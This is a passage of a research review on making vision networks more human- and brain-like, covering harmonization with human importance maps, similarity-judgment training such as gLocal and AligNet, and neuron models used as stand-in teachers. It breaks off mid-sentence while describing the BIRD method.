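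### Predicting IT neurons

If harmonized networks use more human-like features, they might also predict the brain better, even without the direct training on IT recordings that Dapello and colleagues used. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, after noticing that newer ordinary networks predicted IT responses worse as they became more accurate. They found this on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark of brain alignment. Early image classifiers had shown the opposite trend.

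They found the same decline when they tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. A ConvNeXt with 74.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9 percent. Adversarial training made no difference, although Guo and colleagues had found that it made a ResNet50 more like IT.

The new recordings covered 28 photographs. The monkeys saw each one many times in different positions, so the neurons responded to a different part each time. This showed which parts of each photograph excited the neurons. The most accurate networks gave too much weight to the background in their predictions, while harmonized networks were generally better at predicting which parts mattered. The six harmonized networks predicted all three groups of neurons significantly better than any other network, and explained 50 to 60 percent of the variation in their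 activity.

But these neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always paint the faces of animals, so the harmonizer may have helped with these neurons in particular. Linsley and colleagues report results in an appendix for one of the standard Brain-Score datasets that support this explanation. The table shows each harmonized network's match with the human maps, followed by its accuracy and its IT prediction score without and with harmonizing.

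| Network | Match with human maps | ImageNet accuracy | IT prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 72.6% | 73.2% → 75.7% | 0.493 → 0.499 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 73.2% | 74.3% → 75.8% | 0.519 → 0.524 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 52.3% | 75.4% → 77.5% | 0.506 → 0.508 |
| ResNet50 | 45.0% | 76.0% → 77.2% | 0.501 → 0.502 |
| MaxViT Tiny | 45.3% | 78.6% → 78.7% | 0.541 → 0.543 |

The gains in IT prediction are tiny, much smaller than the differences between architectures. An ordinary MaxViT predicts IT better than any of the other four architectures does after harmonizing.

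The evidence for the decline is stronger, since it appears in several datasets, but the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks at increasing scale, brain alignment levelled off instead of falling. Some of the decline may therefore come from the designs and training methods of the most accurate published networks rather than accuracy itself.

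### Attacks on the parts people use

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial attacks change the parts of a picture that people rely on. An attack that has to distort a monkey's face is easier to notice than one that alters the leaves behind it, and may also make the monkey harder for people to recognize. The researchers attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They looked for the smallest change to each photograph that would cause an error, and compared where the change fell with the photograph's ClickMe map.

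More accurate networks required larger changes (a correlation of 0.70), but those changes matched the human maps less well (a correlation of −0.53). For the most accurate network, at 89.6 percent, the average correlation between the attack's changes and the human map was −0.15, so the changes tended to fall outside the parts that people had painted. For a convolutional network with 79 percent accuracy, the average correlation was 0.38.

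Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. A harmonized ResNet50 withstood changes averaging 14.69 in size, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but it was 14 percent more accurate on ordinary pictures. Training on the human maps therefore gave much of the protection of adversarial training without the usual loss of accuracy.

Both results need some caution. The attacks followed the network's gradients, which the harmonizer trains to resemble ClickMe maps, so they unsurprisingly changed the parts people had painted. Each search also took only three steps, and a longer one might find smaller changes, perhaps in the background. An attack restricted to the parts that nobody painted would better test whether a harmonized network ignores them.

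### Training on where people look

Other researchers train networks on where people look, without asking people what they find informative. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) trained a ViT on SALICON's human attention maps for 10,000 photographs. Knights changed only the attention weights, which in a ViT apply to parts of the picture instead of words. One term in the loss penalized differences between the network's attention and the human map, and another kept the network's final representation close to the original. Knights also trained a shuffled control.

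The trained network's attention matched the human maps better than the original's or the control's on all five measures. People attend slightly more to small objects than to large ones, by 0.030 on Knights's scale of attention per unit of area. The original network slightly preferred large objects (−0.007), which training reversed (+0.009), while the control had almost no preference. Training also made the network's attention to people and animals more human-like, but the control showed about half of this change. The control's shuffled maps still tend to emphasize the middle of the picture, which may explain part of their effect.

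Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, and photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. Knights presents this as human-like attention with no loss of accuracy. It also means that more human-like attention did not make the network more robust.

A similar procedure failed with ResNet-50. The correlation between its importance maps and the human ones fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that a ViT can change where it attends without damaging its features because it has separate attention weights, which a ResNet lacks. SALICON uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye movements, so real gaze recordings might work better.

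### Newer architectures

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparisons with hundreds of networks, including 111 as accurate as people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet and four that were more accurate. On Brain-Score, IT prediction improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on the original ImageNet, then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 transformer more accurate than people, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, architecture and variety of training data did not explain which ones predicted IT better.

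The match with ClickMe maps also declined among the most accurate networks, even though the team smoothed the gradients to reduce noise. An adversarially trained ResNet50 matched best. In 2022, with unsmoothed gradients and a different set of networks, DenseNet121 had matched best, so the ranking may depend partly on how researchers calculate the maps.

Networks can also be compared with people without importance maps, using human judgments of specially designed pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four networks, including the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L, on pictures optimized against pairs of them. The targeted networks agreed with people about the category roughly as often as expected by chance. On pictures designed for the other networks, all four agreed with people more often than expected by chance, but less often than people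 agreed with one another. ResNet-101, an older convolutional design, agreed with people more than either transformer did.

A different training objective can also make networks more human-like, without any human maps. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks both to classify pictures and to estimate how probable each picture is. If f_y is the network's score for category y, then

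p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σₖ exp(f_k)

p(x) = Σₖ exp(f_k) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. The same scores serve both purposes, so the team could change the balance between the two objectives while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They trained 11 versions, from pure classification (α = 0) to pure estimation of the picture's probability (α = 1).

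The match with ClickMe maps was highest at α = 0.3. An intermediate value also did best in five other comparisons with people, including judgments of gloss and errors on distorted pictures, but the best value varied. It was 0.8 for predicting how much people disagree about ambiguous pictures. Tuning a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people may therefore not give the best match to their uncertainty.

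## Human similarity judgments compared with neural recordings as targets

The ClickMe maps record which parts of a picture people find informative, but not how people relate one object to another. Most people would say a lizard has more in common with a horse than with a lettuce. A network can label all three correctly without representing this, because classification training only requires it to distinguish the classes. Researchers can train a network on such relations by asking people which things are alike and using the answers as a target, as they would use a similarity table from brain recordings.

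### From odd-one-out choices to a loss

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths made an early proposal in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They kept a network's features fixed and learned only how much each feature should count when calculating similarity, so that the results would fit people's judgments.

Later work mostly uses triplet judgments, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, implying that the other two are the most similar pair. The main collection, from the THINGS project, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects.

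To compare a network with these choices, let S_ij be the dot product of its representations of pictures i and j. The probability that i and j are the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

Suppose the pictures show a cat, a dog and a teapot, and the network's similarities are 2 for cat and dog, 0.5 for cat and teapot, and 0 for dog and teapot. The three exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the teapot is the odd one out with probability 0.74, the dog with 0.16 and the cat with 0.10. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picked the teapot and 1.81 if the person picked the dog. Training lowers the loss by moving the two pictures the person did not pick closer together relative to the other two pairs.

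### Rearranging categories without disturbing their members

Three objects drawn at random usually belong to very different categories, so the THINGS choices contain a lot of information about how categories relate but very little about differences within them. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that training on these choices can be harmful for this reason. They worked mainly with versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. They left the network unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its final representation, x′ = Wx + b.

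The "naive" transformation minimized the triplet loss with only a general penalty on large weights. It matched people's choices much better but disrupted the fine structure. The nearest neighbour stayed the same for only 12 percent of ImageNet test pictures.

The second version, called gLocal, adds two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × triplet loss + α × local loss + λ‖W − cI‖²

The local loss compares each ImageNet picture's similarities to other pictures before and after the transformation, and most heavily penalizes changes in its similarities to close neighbours. The last term keeps W near a multiple of the identity matrix I, which would only rescale the representation. With gLocal, 76 percent of pictures kept their nearest neighbour. The table shows the results for one large CLIP network.

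| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Accuracy with five labelled examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The second row measures few-shot learning, in which a simple classifier learns new classes from a few examples. Anomaly detection means noticing that a picture doesn't belong to a given class. Guessing would score 50 on it.

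The two transformations agree with people almost equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. The information that training destroys therefore matters, as well as how human-like the broad arrangement becomes.

gLocal improved accuracy most when the classes were broad. On a task with 13 broad categories, where the test pictures showed kinds of objects that were not in the examples, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. On the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100, it rose by less than one percentage point. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad tasks but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear transformation can only rearrange concepts a network already represents, and that ImageNet networks may lack some concepts that people use.

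Training the transformation on deliberately wrong choices either changed nothing or made few-shot learning substantially worse, so the benefit depended on what people had chosen.

### AligNet

A linear transformation can't change the features inside a network, and 1,854 photographs are too few to retrain one safely. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues addressed this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They used the human similarity judgments to build a teacher model, which then labelled far more pictures to create a dataset called AligNet.

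The teacher was a large version of SigLIP, another network that learns from pictures and captions. The team fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices, much as before, but replaced each choice with three probabilities. A statistical model estimated these probabilities from the whole collection, so that the teacher would also learn which triplets people find ambiguous. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7 percent.

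Next, they used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each. Finally, they trained a range of student networks with

loss = Σ p log(p / q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. For the cat, dog and teapot above, a student that gave each pair a probability of one third would have a loss of 0.35, and a student that matched the teacher would have none. The second term keeps the student's weights θ near their original values θ₀, which protects what it already knows.

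To test the students, the team collected new judgments from 473 people on triplets of ImageNet pictures, drawn either from three different categories or from a single one. The table gives the share of triplets on which each network agreed with the majority. The middle column comes from a control in the preprint of the same title by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), who trained the students in the same way but with a teacher that had never learned from human choices.

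| Triplets | Student | Original | Teacher without human choices | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Different categories | DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Different categories | SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| Same category | ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Same category | DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| Same category | SigLIP | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

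The ViT-B in the table learned from ImageNet labels, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. On different categories, the ViT-B started barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. All three students ended up above the human figure of 61.9 percent. That figure is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four who judged the same triplet, so a network that predicts majorities well can beat a typical individual. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, scored 61.3 percent on both kinds of triplet.

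The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On triplets from different categories, the original networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer (correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). After training, the correlations were about 0.5.

### How much the human choices contributed

AligNet also improved performance on tasks unrelated to similarity. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the networks improved on four tests of distribution shift, which used, for example, different breeds of dog for training and testing. They also improved by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

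Most of the gain in learning from a single example came from imitating a large, capable teacher, whether or not it had learned from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that students gained nearly as much from a teacher that had not been trained on human choices. The human choices added a small but statistically significant benefit, with better results in 80 of 110 combinations. They mattered much more for agreement with people, as the table shows.

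The team sees a hint that the human part of the data matters more for distribution shift. The original teacher network also improved on all four tests when trained on AligNet, and it could hardly have gained from imitating a stronger network. But the training also involved ten million new comparisons among ImageNet pictures, which might have helped by themselves.

The teacher was necessary in practice. Training students directly on the 4.7 million THINGS choices nearly always reduced their one-example accuracy on ImageNet. These students even matched held-out THINGS choices less well than students trained with AligNet, probably because they overfitted to so few photographs. Random triplets also worked consistently worse than triplets drawn from clusters.

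The preprint also compares AligNet with adversarial training and finds that they perform about equally on average. The comparison uses variants of ImageNet rather than the deliberate attacks that adversarial training is meant to resist, and the figures for adversarial training come from another group's survey. On corrupted pictures, the AligNet ViT-B scores 72.3 percent and the adversarially trained one 36.6. But AligNet raised the accuracy of the team's own networks on corrupted pictures by an average of only 1.8 points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups trained or tested their networks.

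### A behavioural target that improves the neural match

Dapello and colleagues found that training on IT recordings can make a network's errors more human-like. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the reverse may also hold. They broke down the representations of 162 networks into 50 dimensions each, such as one with high values for pictures of animals, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other networks. Networks with more of these shared dimensions better predicted both human triplet choices and recordings from macaque IT.

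They then compared nine AligNet networks with their originals. The shared dimensions became more prominent in eight of the nine, and predictions of both human triplet choices and IT recordings improved. The training used no brain data, so people's judgments and monkeys' neural responses must share some structure that the original networks lacked or underused.

The test favoured AligNet, because the IT recordings cover the same 1,854 kinds of object as the human judgments behind it. Part of the gain may also have come from SigLIP, the teacher model, rather than from the human judgments. Running the same test on students whose teacher was not trained on those judgments would separate the two effects.

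### The U-shaped link with few-shot learning

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue that a network's ability to learn from few examples has a U-shaped relationship with its agreement with people. On their account, networks with intermediate agreement do worst, so more agreement is not always better.

Their argument treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is more like a cat than a teapot. If the two represent the world differently, some answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the probability of this. Information theory gives the amount of useful information per answer as

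C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/C. With perfect agreement, C is 1. At ε = 0.1 the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at ε = 0.4 about 34 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers are worthless. But at ε = 0.9 the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that nearly every answer is reversed can simply reverse it back.

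Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Networks with either high or low agreement with people did better at few-shot learning on CIFAR-100 than those near the average, even after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy. With one example per class, distance from average agreement explained about 20 percent of the variation in few-shot accuracy. The pattern was similar for unusual renditions of objects, such as paintings and toys. On these images, the five networks closest to people by one measure of agreement averaged 61.6 percent accuracy, the five furthest averaged 51.3 percent, and five in the middle averaged 39.2 percent.

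The data fit the theory less closely than the U shape suggests. In the theory, the low point is at 50 percent agreement, where a network's answers are unrelated to people's, and the left arm consists of networks that systematically reverse human judgments. In the experiment, the middle is the average agreement for these 491 networks, which need not be near 50 percent. The left arm may instead contain networks that perform well for other reasons. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low agreement and learned well from few examples.

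The naive transformation of CLIP is an exception to the right arm too, because it raised agreement with people by 13 points but cut few-shot accuracy by 20 points. So high agreement doesn't guarantee good few-shot learning, at least when researchers train for agreement directly. The correlation across existing networks may partly reflect some other factor that made some of them both human-like and good at learning.

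### Eight categories instead of human judgments

Much of what AligNet teaches is how to separate broad categories, such as animals and furniture. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) shows that a network can learn human-like similarities from such categories without any similarity judgments.

They took the representations of all ImageNet training pictures in an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction in which the representations varied most. They split the pictures at the median along this direction to get two classes. Splitting along the next two directions as well gave eight classes, each with a very mixed set of pictures. They then trained networks from scratch to name the class. A label for one of eight classes carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for ImageNet's usual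 1,000 classes.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human fMRI and macaque IT recordings at least as well as the same design trained on 1,000 classes. They also matched the similarities people perceive among the THINGS objects more closely than every other network tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The advantage over 1,000-class training held for 82 percent of the objects. A network trained on about 10,000 pictures with coarse labels beat one trained on the full set of more than a million with the usual labels.

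Coarse classes based on raw pixel values produced networks that matched the brain less well than an untrained one. But eight classes defined by hand, which combined three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor), produced a network that matched human fMRI about as well as one trained on 1,000 classes, and matched human similarity judgments better.

The method uses some human knowledge. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and the handmade classes came from research on how the brain's visual system is organized. But Mehta and Bonner found similar trends with labels from DINOv3, which learns without captions, so written descriptions aren't essential.

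The result makes high agreement with human similarity judgments weaker evidence of human-like vision. If three bits per picture are enough, the score must depend heavily on getting a few large groups right. The networks in the comparison had learned from labels, captions or pictures alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether coarse labels would beat AligNet. Eight classes also don't teach a network to tell a robin from a wren, and Mehta and Bonner suggest starting with coarse classes and adding finer ones later. They measured similarity to brains and people, which leaves open whether their networks also learn better from few examples or cope better with distribution shift.

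### Where human alignment hurts

Even the careful methods worsen results on some tests. gLocal made the two CLIP networks trained on the public LAION collections slightly less accurate at recognizing textures and CIFAR-100's narrow classes. AligNet lowered or failed to raise accuracy in eight of the 40 tests with one example per class. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, and SigLIP2, a stronger successor, did no better or slightly worse on unusual variants of ImageNet. In a test of how people perceive distortions in small image patches, DINOv1 became significantly less human-like, though by less than one point.

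Most of these losses are small. A plausible common cause is that training on judgments about whole objects rewards a network for ignoring texture and detail that some tasks need. The losses in SigLIP and SigLIP2 also suggest that stronger starting networks have less to gain.

Human similarity judgments could be a poor guide for problems that people don't solve by looking. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where a network should reflect physical laws. They found that a network's agreement with people about photographs predicted its few-shot learning less well for pictures of clothing than for CIFAR-100, and even less well for handwritten digits. Both they and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that networks may copy people's biases and mistakes along with their knowledge.

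### Judgments against recordings

Judgments are far cheaper to collect than neural recordings. AligNet's test participants received £8.47, including a bonus, for about 45 minutes and 330 triplets, or roughly 2.6 pence per choice. At that rate, the whole set of THINGS judgments would cost about £120,000. Muttenthaler and colleagues call judgments expensive compared with labels and captions. Recordings require either a scanner and its staff or surgery on animals, so they come from very few brains. The Natural Scenes Dataset has recordings from eight people, and the large set of THINGS recordings from macaque IT comes from two monkeys, while the THINGS judgments come from more than 12,000 people.

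Each judgment contains much less information than a neural recording, however. One choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits, while showing a picture once produces a number for every electrode or voxel. The share of possible triplets that the judgments cover also falls quickly as the number of objects grows. There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, and the THINGS collection covers less than half a percent of them. This sample is enough only because a few dozen underlying dimensions account for most of people's choices.

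Similarity judgments and neural recordings are both noisy. Two people make the same odd-one-out choice on a THINGS triplet about two thirds of the time, compared with one third by chance. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but much of it is real ambiguity, since people take longer over the triplets they disagree about. AligNet includes this ambiguity in its training target. Researchers who use brain recordings mostly want to remove the variation between showings of the same picture.

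The similarity judgments cover only one photograph of each object, so they can't show how similarity depends on viewpoint or background, while the IT recordings cover 12 photographs of each. The judgments also reflect what people conclude after a few seconds' thought, and they mainly constrain a network's last layers. Neural recordings can also provide targets for early and intermediate layers. That may be why the clearest benefits of training on V1 data are in robustness to noise and small pixel changes, which similarity judgments hardly address.

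Human similarity judgments have the stronger record of improving learning from few examples and performance under distribution shift. AligNet also achieved its gains in much more capable networks than the ResNets and CORnets used in most brain-data experiments. Neural recordings have the stronger record on adversarial attacks, mainly because that is what researchers using them tested. The evidence doesn't settle which target is better, since the studies differ in their networks, training pictures and tests. A direct comparison is possible because the macaque recordings and the human judgments cover some of the same objects. Researchers could train one copy of a network on the recordings, another on the judgments and a third on both, then give all three the same tests.

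## The shortage of recordings and models of neurons as stand-in teachers

Neural recordings cover few stimuli as well as few brains. Li and colleagues trained on mouse responses to 5,000 photographs, and Safarani and colleagues on monkey responses to 24,000. According to Mineault and colleagues, the IT recordings used in Dapello and colleagues' study covered 188 neurons and 2,880 images. By comparison, ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures.

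The gap is as wide for sound. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives, across all species and methods. The speech model Whisper alone learned from 680,000 hours of audio. The largest share of the neural data comes from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, whom hospitals often monitor continuously for a week. Training on brain data requires a matching record of what the patient saw or heard, and most of those hours probably have none.

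The archives held about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, equivalent to only about 330 one-hour sessions recording 10,000 neurons each. Ten datasets account for more than 94 percent of the neuron-hours in the main archive for such data. These ten come mostly from mice and zebrafish, and only one is from macaques.

The number of neurons researchers can record at once is growing quickly, especially with imaging. Mineault and colleagues estimate that it doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Over a decade, that is about a 4-fold increase with electrodes and a 76-fold increase with imaging. If the trends continue, recordings of 10,000 neurons with electrodes will be common in 2035, and imaging will reach 10 million neurons.

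Recording more neurons gives more detail about the response to each photograph, but showing an animal more photographs takes more recording time. A mouse that sees one photograph a second for an hour sees 3,600, whether the microscope covers 8,000 neurons or 8 million.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), for example, combined 323 sessions from 73 mice into one of the largest collections so far, with 2.3 million neurons and more than 150 billion measurements. That is about 65,000 measurements per neuron, which take between 1.3 and 3 hours to record, depending on the microscope's speed. The total is large because each moment of video adds one measurement for every neuron under the microscope, and an average session had about 7,000 neurons.

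Willeke and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters on these data to predict the neurons' activity. Beyond 80 million parameters, larger models were hardly more accurate, but adding recording sessions kept improving the predictions. They conclude that the supply of recordings now limits such models more than their size does.

### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

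To get more out of a small set of recordings, several of the vision experiments trained networks on the outputs of models that predict neurons' responses. Most of these models have a core, which turns a picture or video into a set of features, and a linear readout for each neuron. Recordings from many animals can train one core, because visual neurons in different animals respond to similar features.

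Mineault and colleagues found that the share of a neuron's explainable variation that a model captures is roughly

explained share = R² × σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants for a given core. R² is the most that the core could explain with unlimited data from the neuron. If it is 0.6, no amount of further recording from that neuron will take the model past 60 percent.

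Cores also improve far more slowly than readouts with more data. When Mineault and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to results from mouse V1, the slope was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data in a readout takes about 185 times as much in a core. Sharing a core across animals makes the data requirement more manageable.

They also projected that a model would need about 3 hours of recordings in macaque V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4 to explain 80 percent of the explainable variation. A session with an electrode probe lasts three or four hours, so V4 would need recordings over several days. These projections apply to pictures similar to those used to fit the model.

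Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, tested a model on less familiar stimuli. They trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos, with about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. The prediction for neuron n is

rₙ = wₙ · φ(x, s)[pₙ]

Here x is the video, adjusted for where the mouse was looking, and s is the mouse's running speed and pupil size. The core φ turns these into features at each position in the visual field. The readout takes the 512 features at the neuron's preferred position pₙ and multiplies them by the neuron's weights wₙ.

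For each new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted the other parts. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise would allow. On new natural videos, models with the shared core passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from the new mouse, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. On drifting striped patterns, which were not in the training data for either kind of model, those with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while the others again needed more than an hour.

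Squaring this score gives roughly the share of explainable variation that the model captures, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42 percent and 0.55 to about 30 percent. These models are accurate by the standards of the field but leave more than half of each neuron's repeatable response unexplained.

Wang and colleagues also applied the core to MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of brain. Each scan provided only about 42 minutes of training data. The shared core raised the models' scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. A simple classifier identified a neuron's anatomical type from its readout weights 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for guessing. The model had no anatomical data, so its weights must reflect something about the neurons themselves.

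OmniMouse has since beaten the winning entry in the main track of a 2023 competition to predict the activity of mouse neurons, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.29. These scores are lower partly because they measure how well predictions match the neurons' responses to single showings, without correcting for noise.

### What a neuron model can teach

A neuron model can provide a target for any picture, including every picture in a classification dataset and any cropped or recoloured version of it. Its output is also the same each time a picture is shown, which probably helped in the mouse experiment. In simulations by Mineault and colleagues, enough noise in a teacher's activity removed its benefit entirely.

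Researchers can also remove the effects of behaviour by giving the model the same running speed and pupil size for every picture. This may be the smallest of the advantages, since the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' model fell by only 2.8 percent when they left out the behavioural inputs.

As a control in their fMRI experiment, Shao and colleagues also guided a classifier with an untrained model with random weights. This classifier was about as easy to fool as an ordinary one, so the fMRI model's design alone did not produce the benefit.

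Neuron models can also train other neuron models. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) describes a model of macaque V4 built in three stages. Researchers adapted a large existing vision network to imaging data from three monkeys, used its predictions for a large set of pictures to train a compact network, and then fine-tuned the compact network on the real recordings. The last stage can correct errors that the compact network copied from the larger model.

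A classifier that learns from a neuron model usually has no such correction. All of the neuron model's information about the brain comes from the original recordings, no matter how many pictures it labels. For pictures unlike those in the recordings, the model's predictions depend heavily on its design.

This matters most for adversarial attacks, because the neuron model is an artificial network and may be vulnerable to them itself. Suppose a faint change to a picture would add one spike to a real neuron's response but ten to the model's prediction. A student that copies the model on such pictures will learn to be ten times too sensitive. It might learn this even from clean pictures alone, just as the student of Safarani and colleagues' Oracle became robust without training on corrupted ones.

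Mineault and colleagues call the lack of recordings of brain responses to attacked images a bottleneck. They suggest using the neuron model to choose the images, showing these to the animal and training the model on the results. Guo and colleagues did this with 21 recording sites in monkey IT. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a similar procedure in mice. Researchers fitted a model to responses to 5,100 photographs, used it to design new images, and recorded the same neurons' responses to them. This kind of experiment can test a model on the images where its predictions are least certain. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues knew of no study that had trained a network purely to imitate neurons at scale and then measured its resistance to attacks.

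### Models of the human brain

The largest models of human brain activity predict fMRI recordings. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) introduced Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts responses across the whole brain to video, sound and text. They assembled 1,118 hours of recordings from 720 people, trained the model on 452 hours from just 25 of them, and used the other 695 to test whether it worked for new people and new stimuli.

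TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average response better than most members' own recordings did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice the median person's. This is partly because one person's recording contains noise that the average and the model's prediction don't. Accuracy kept rising without a plateau as d'Ascoli and colleagues added training data, though each further gain required a larger increase in data.

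The model also reproduced some classic findings, such as which areas respond most to faces and places. In an outside test with charts, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) found that the model predicted the direction of 11 of 14 effects from an earlier fMRI study. If the effects were independent, guessing would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. The agreement was mostly in visual areas.

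For speech, a much smaller model can outperform TRIBE v2 in some brain areas. *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) brain-tuned Wav2vec2.0 on fMRI from six people watching the television series *Friends* and tested it on 324 people listening to stories. It predicted the group response more accurately than TRIBE v2 in auditory and temporal language areas, about equally well in frontal language areas, and less accurately in one region toward the back of the brain. Without brain-tuning, its performance fell to about 60 percent of the full model's.

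RABBiT predicts each response as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. To fit a new person, Moussa and Toneva adjusted only the deviation, so they had to learn about 115,000 numbers instead of the roughly 200 million in a standard readout. Five minutes of that person's data were enough to improve the predictions. However, adding the Moth story recordings to the training data did not consistently help. More data of the same kind may improve a brain model, but combining datasets from different projects is harder.

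So far, researchers have mainly used synthetic fMRI to train decoders, which work out from brain activity what a person is looking at. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) used TRIBE v2 to predict responses to new photographs, trained decoders on these predictions and real recordings, and tested them on real brain activity. With the synthetic data, the decoders ranked the correct photograph among their top ten up to 68 percent more often. On BOLD5000, a set of fMRI recordings of people viewing photographs, about 4 hours of real data plus synthetic data worked as well as the full 13.3 hours of real data.

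The benefit was greatest when real data were scarce, and adding too much synthetic data stopped helping or made the decoder worse. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the best ratio was about eight synthetic responses for each real one, and a simple linear decoder trained only on synthetic data did no better than chance. TRIBE v2 predicts the responses of an average brain, but a decoder has to decode a particular person's. The input was also unfamiliar to TRIBE v2, which had learned from moving video, because Benchetrit and colleagues showed it each photograph as a three-second still. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) instead fits the model to recordings from the person being decoded before generating new ones.

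An average brain might be a good teacher for a vision network, which doesn't need to match any one person. But TRIBE v2 gets its features from existing AI models of video, sound and language, so a student trained on its outputs would partly be copying those models, much as AligNet's students gained from imitating SigLIP. The mouse models have less of this problem, because Willeke and colleagues started the visual part of OmniMouse from random weights, and Wang and colleagues trained their whole model to predict neurons' activity.

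### Transferring robustness without a brain

If a student can learn from an artificial stand-in for the brain, it may not need the brain at all. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, took the idea of matching representations from work on neural data and applied it to ordinary networks. They chose a teacher that already behaved well and fine-tuned a student with the loss

loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA)

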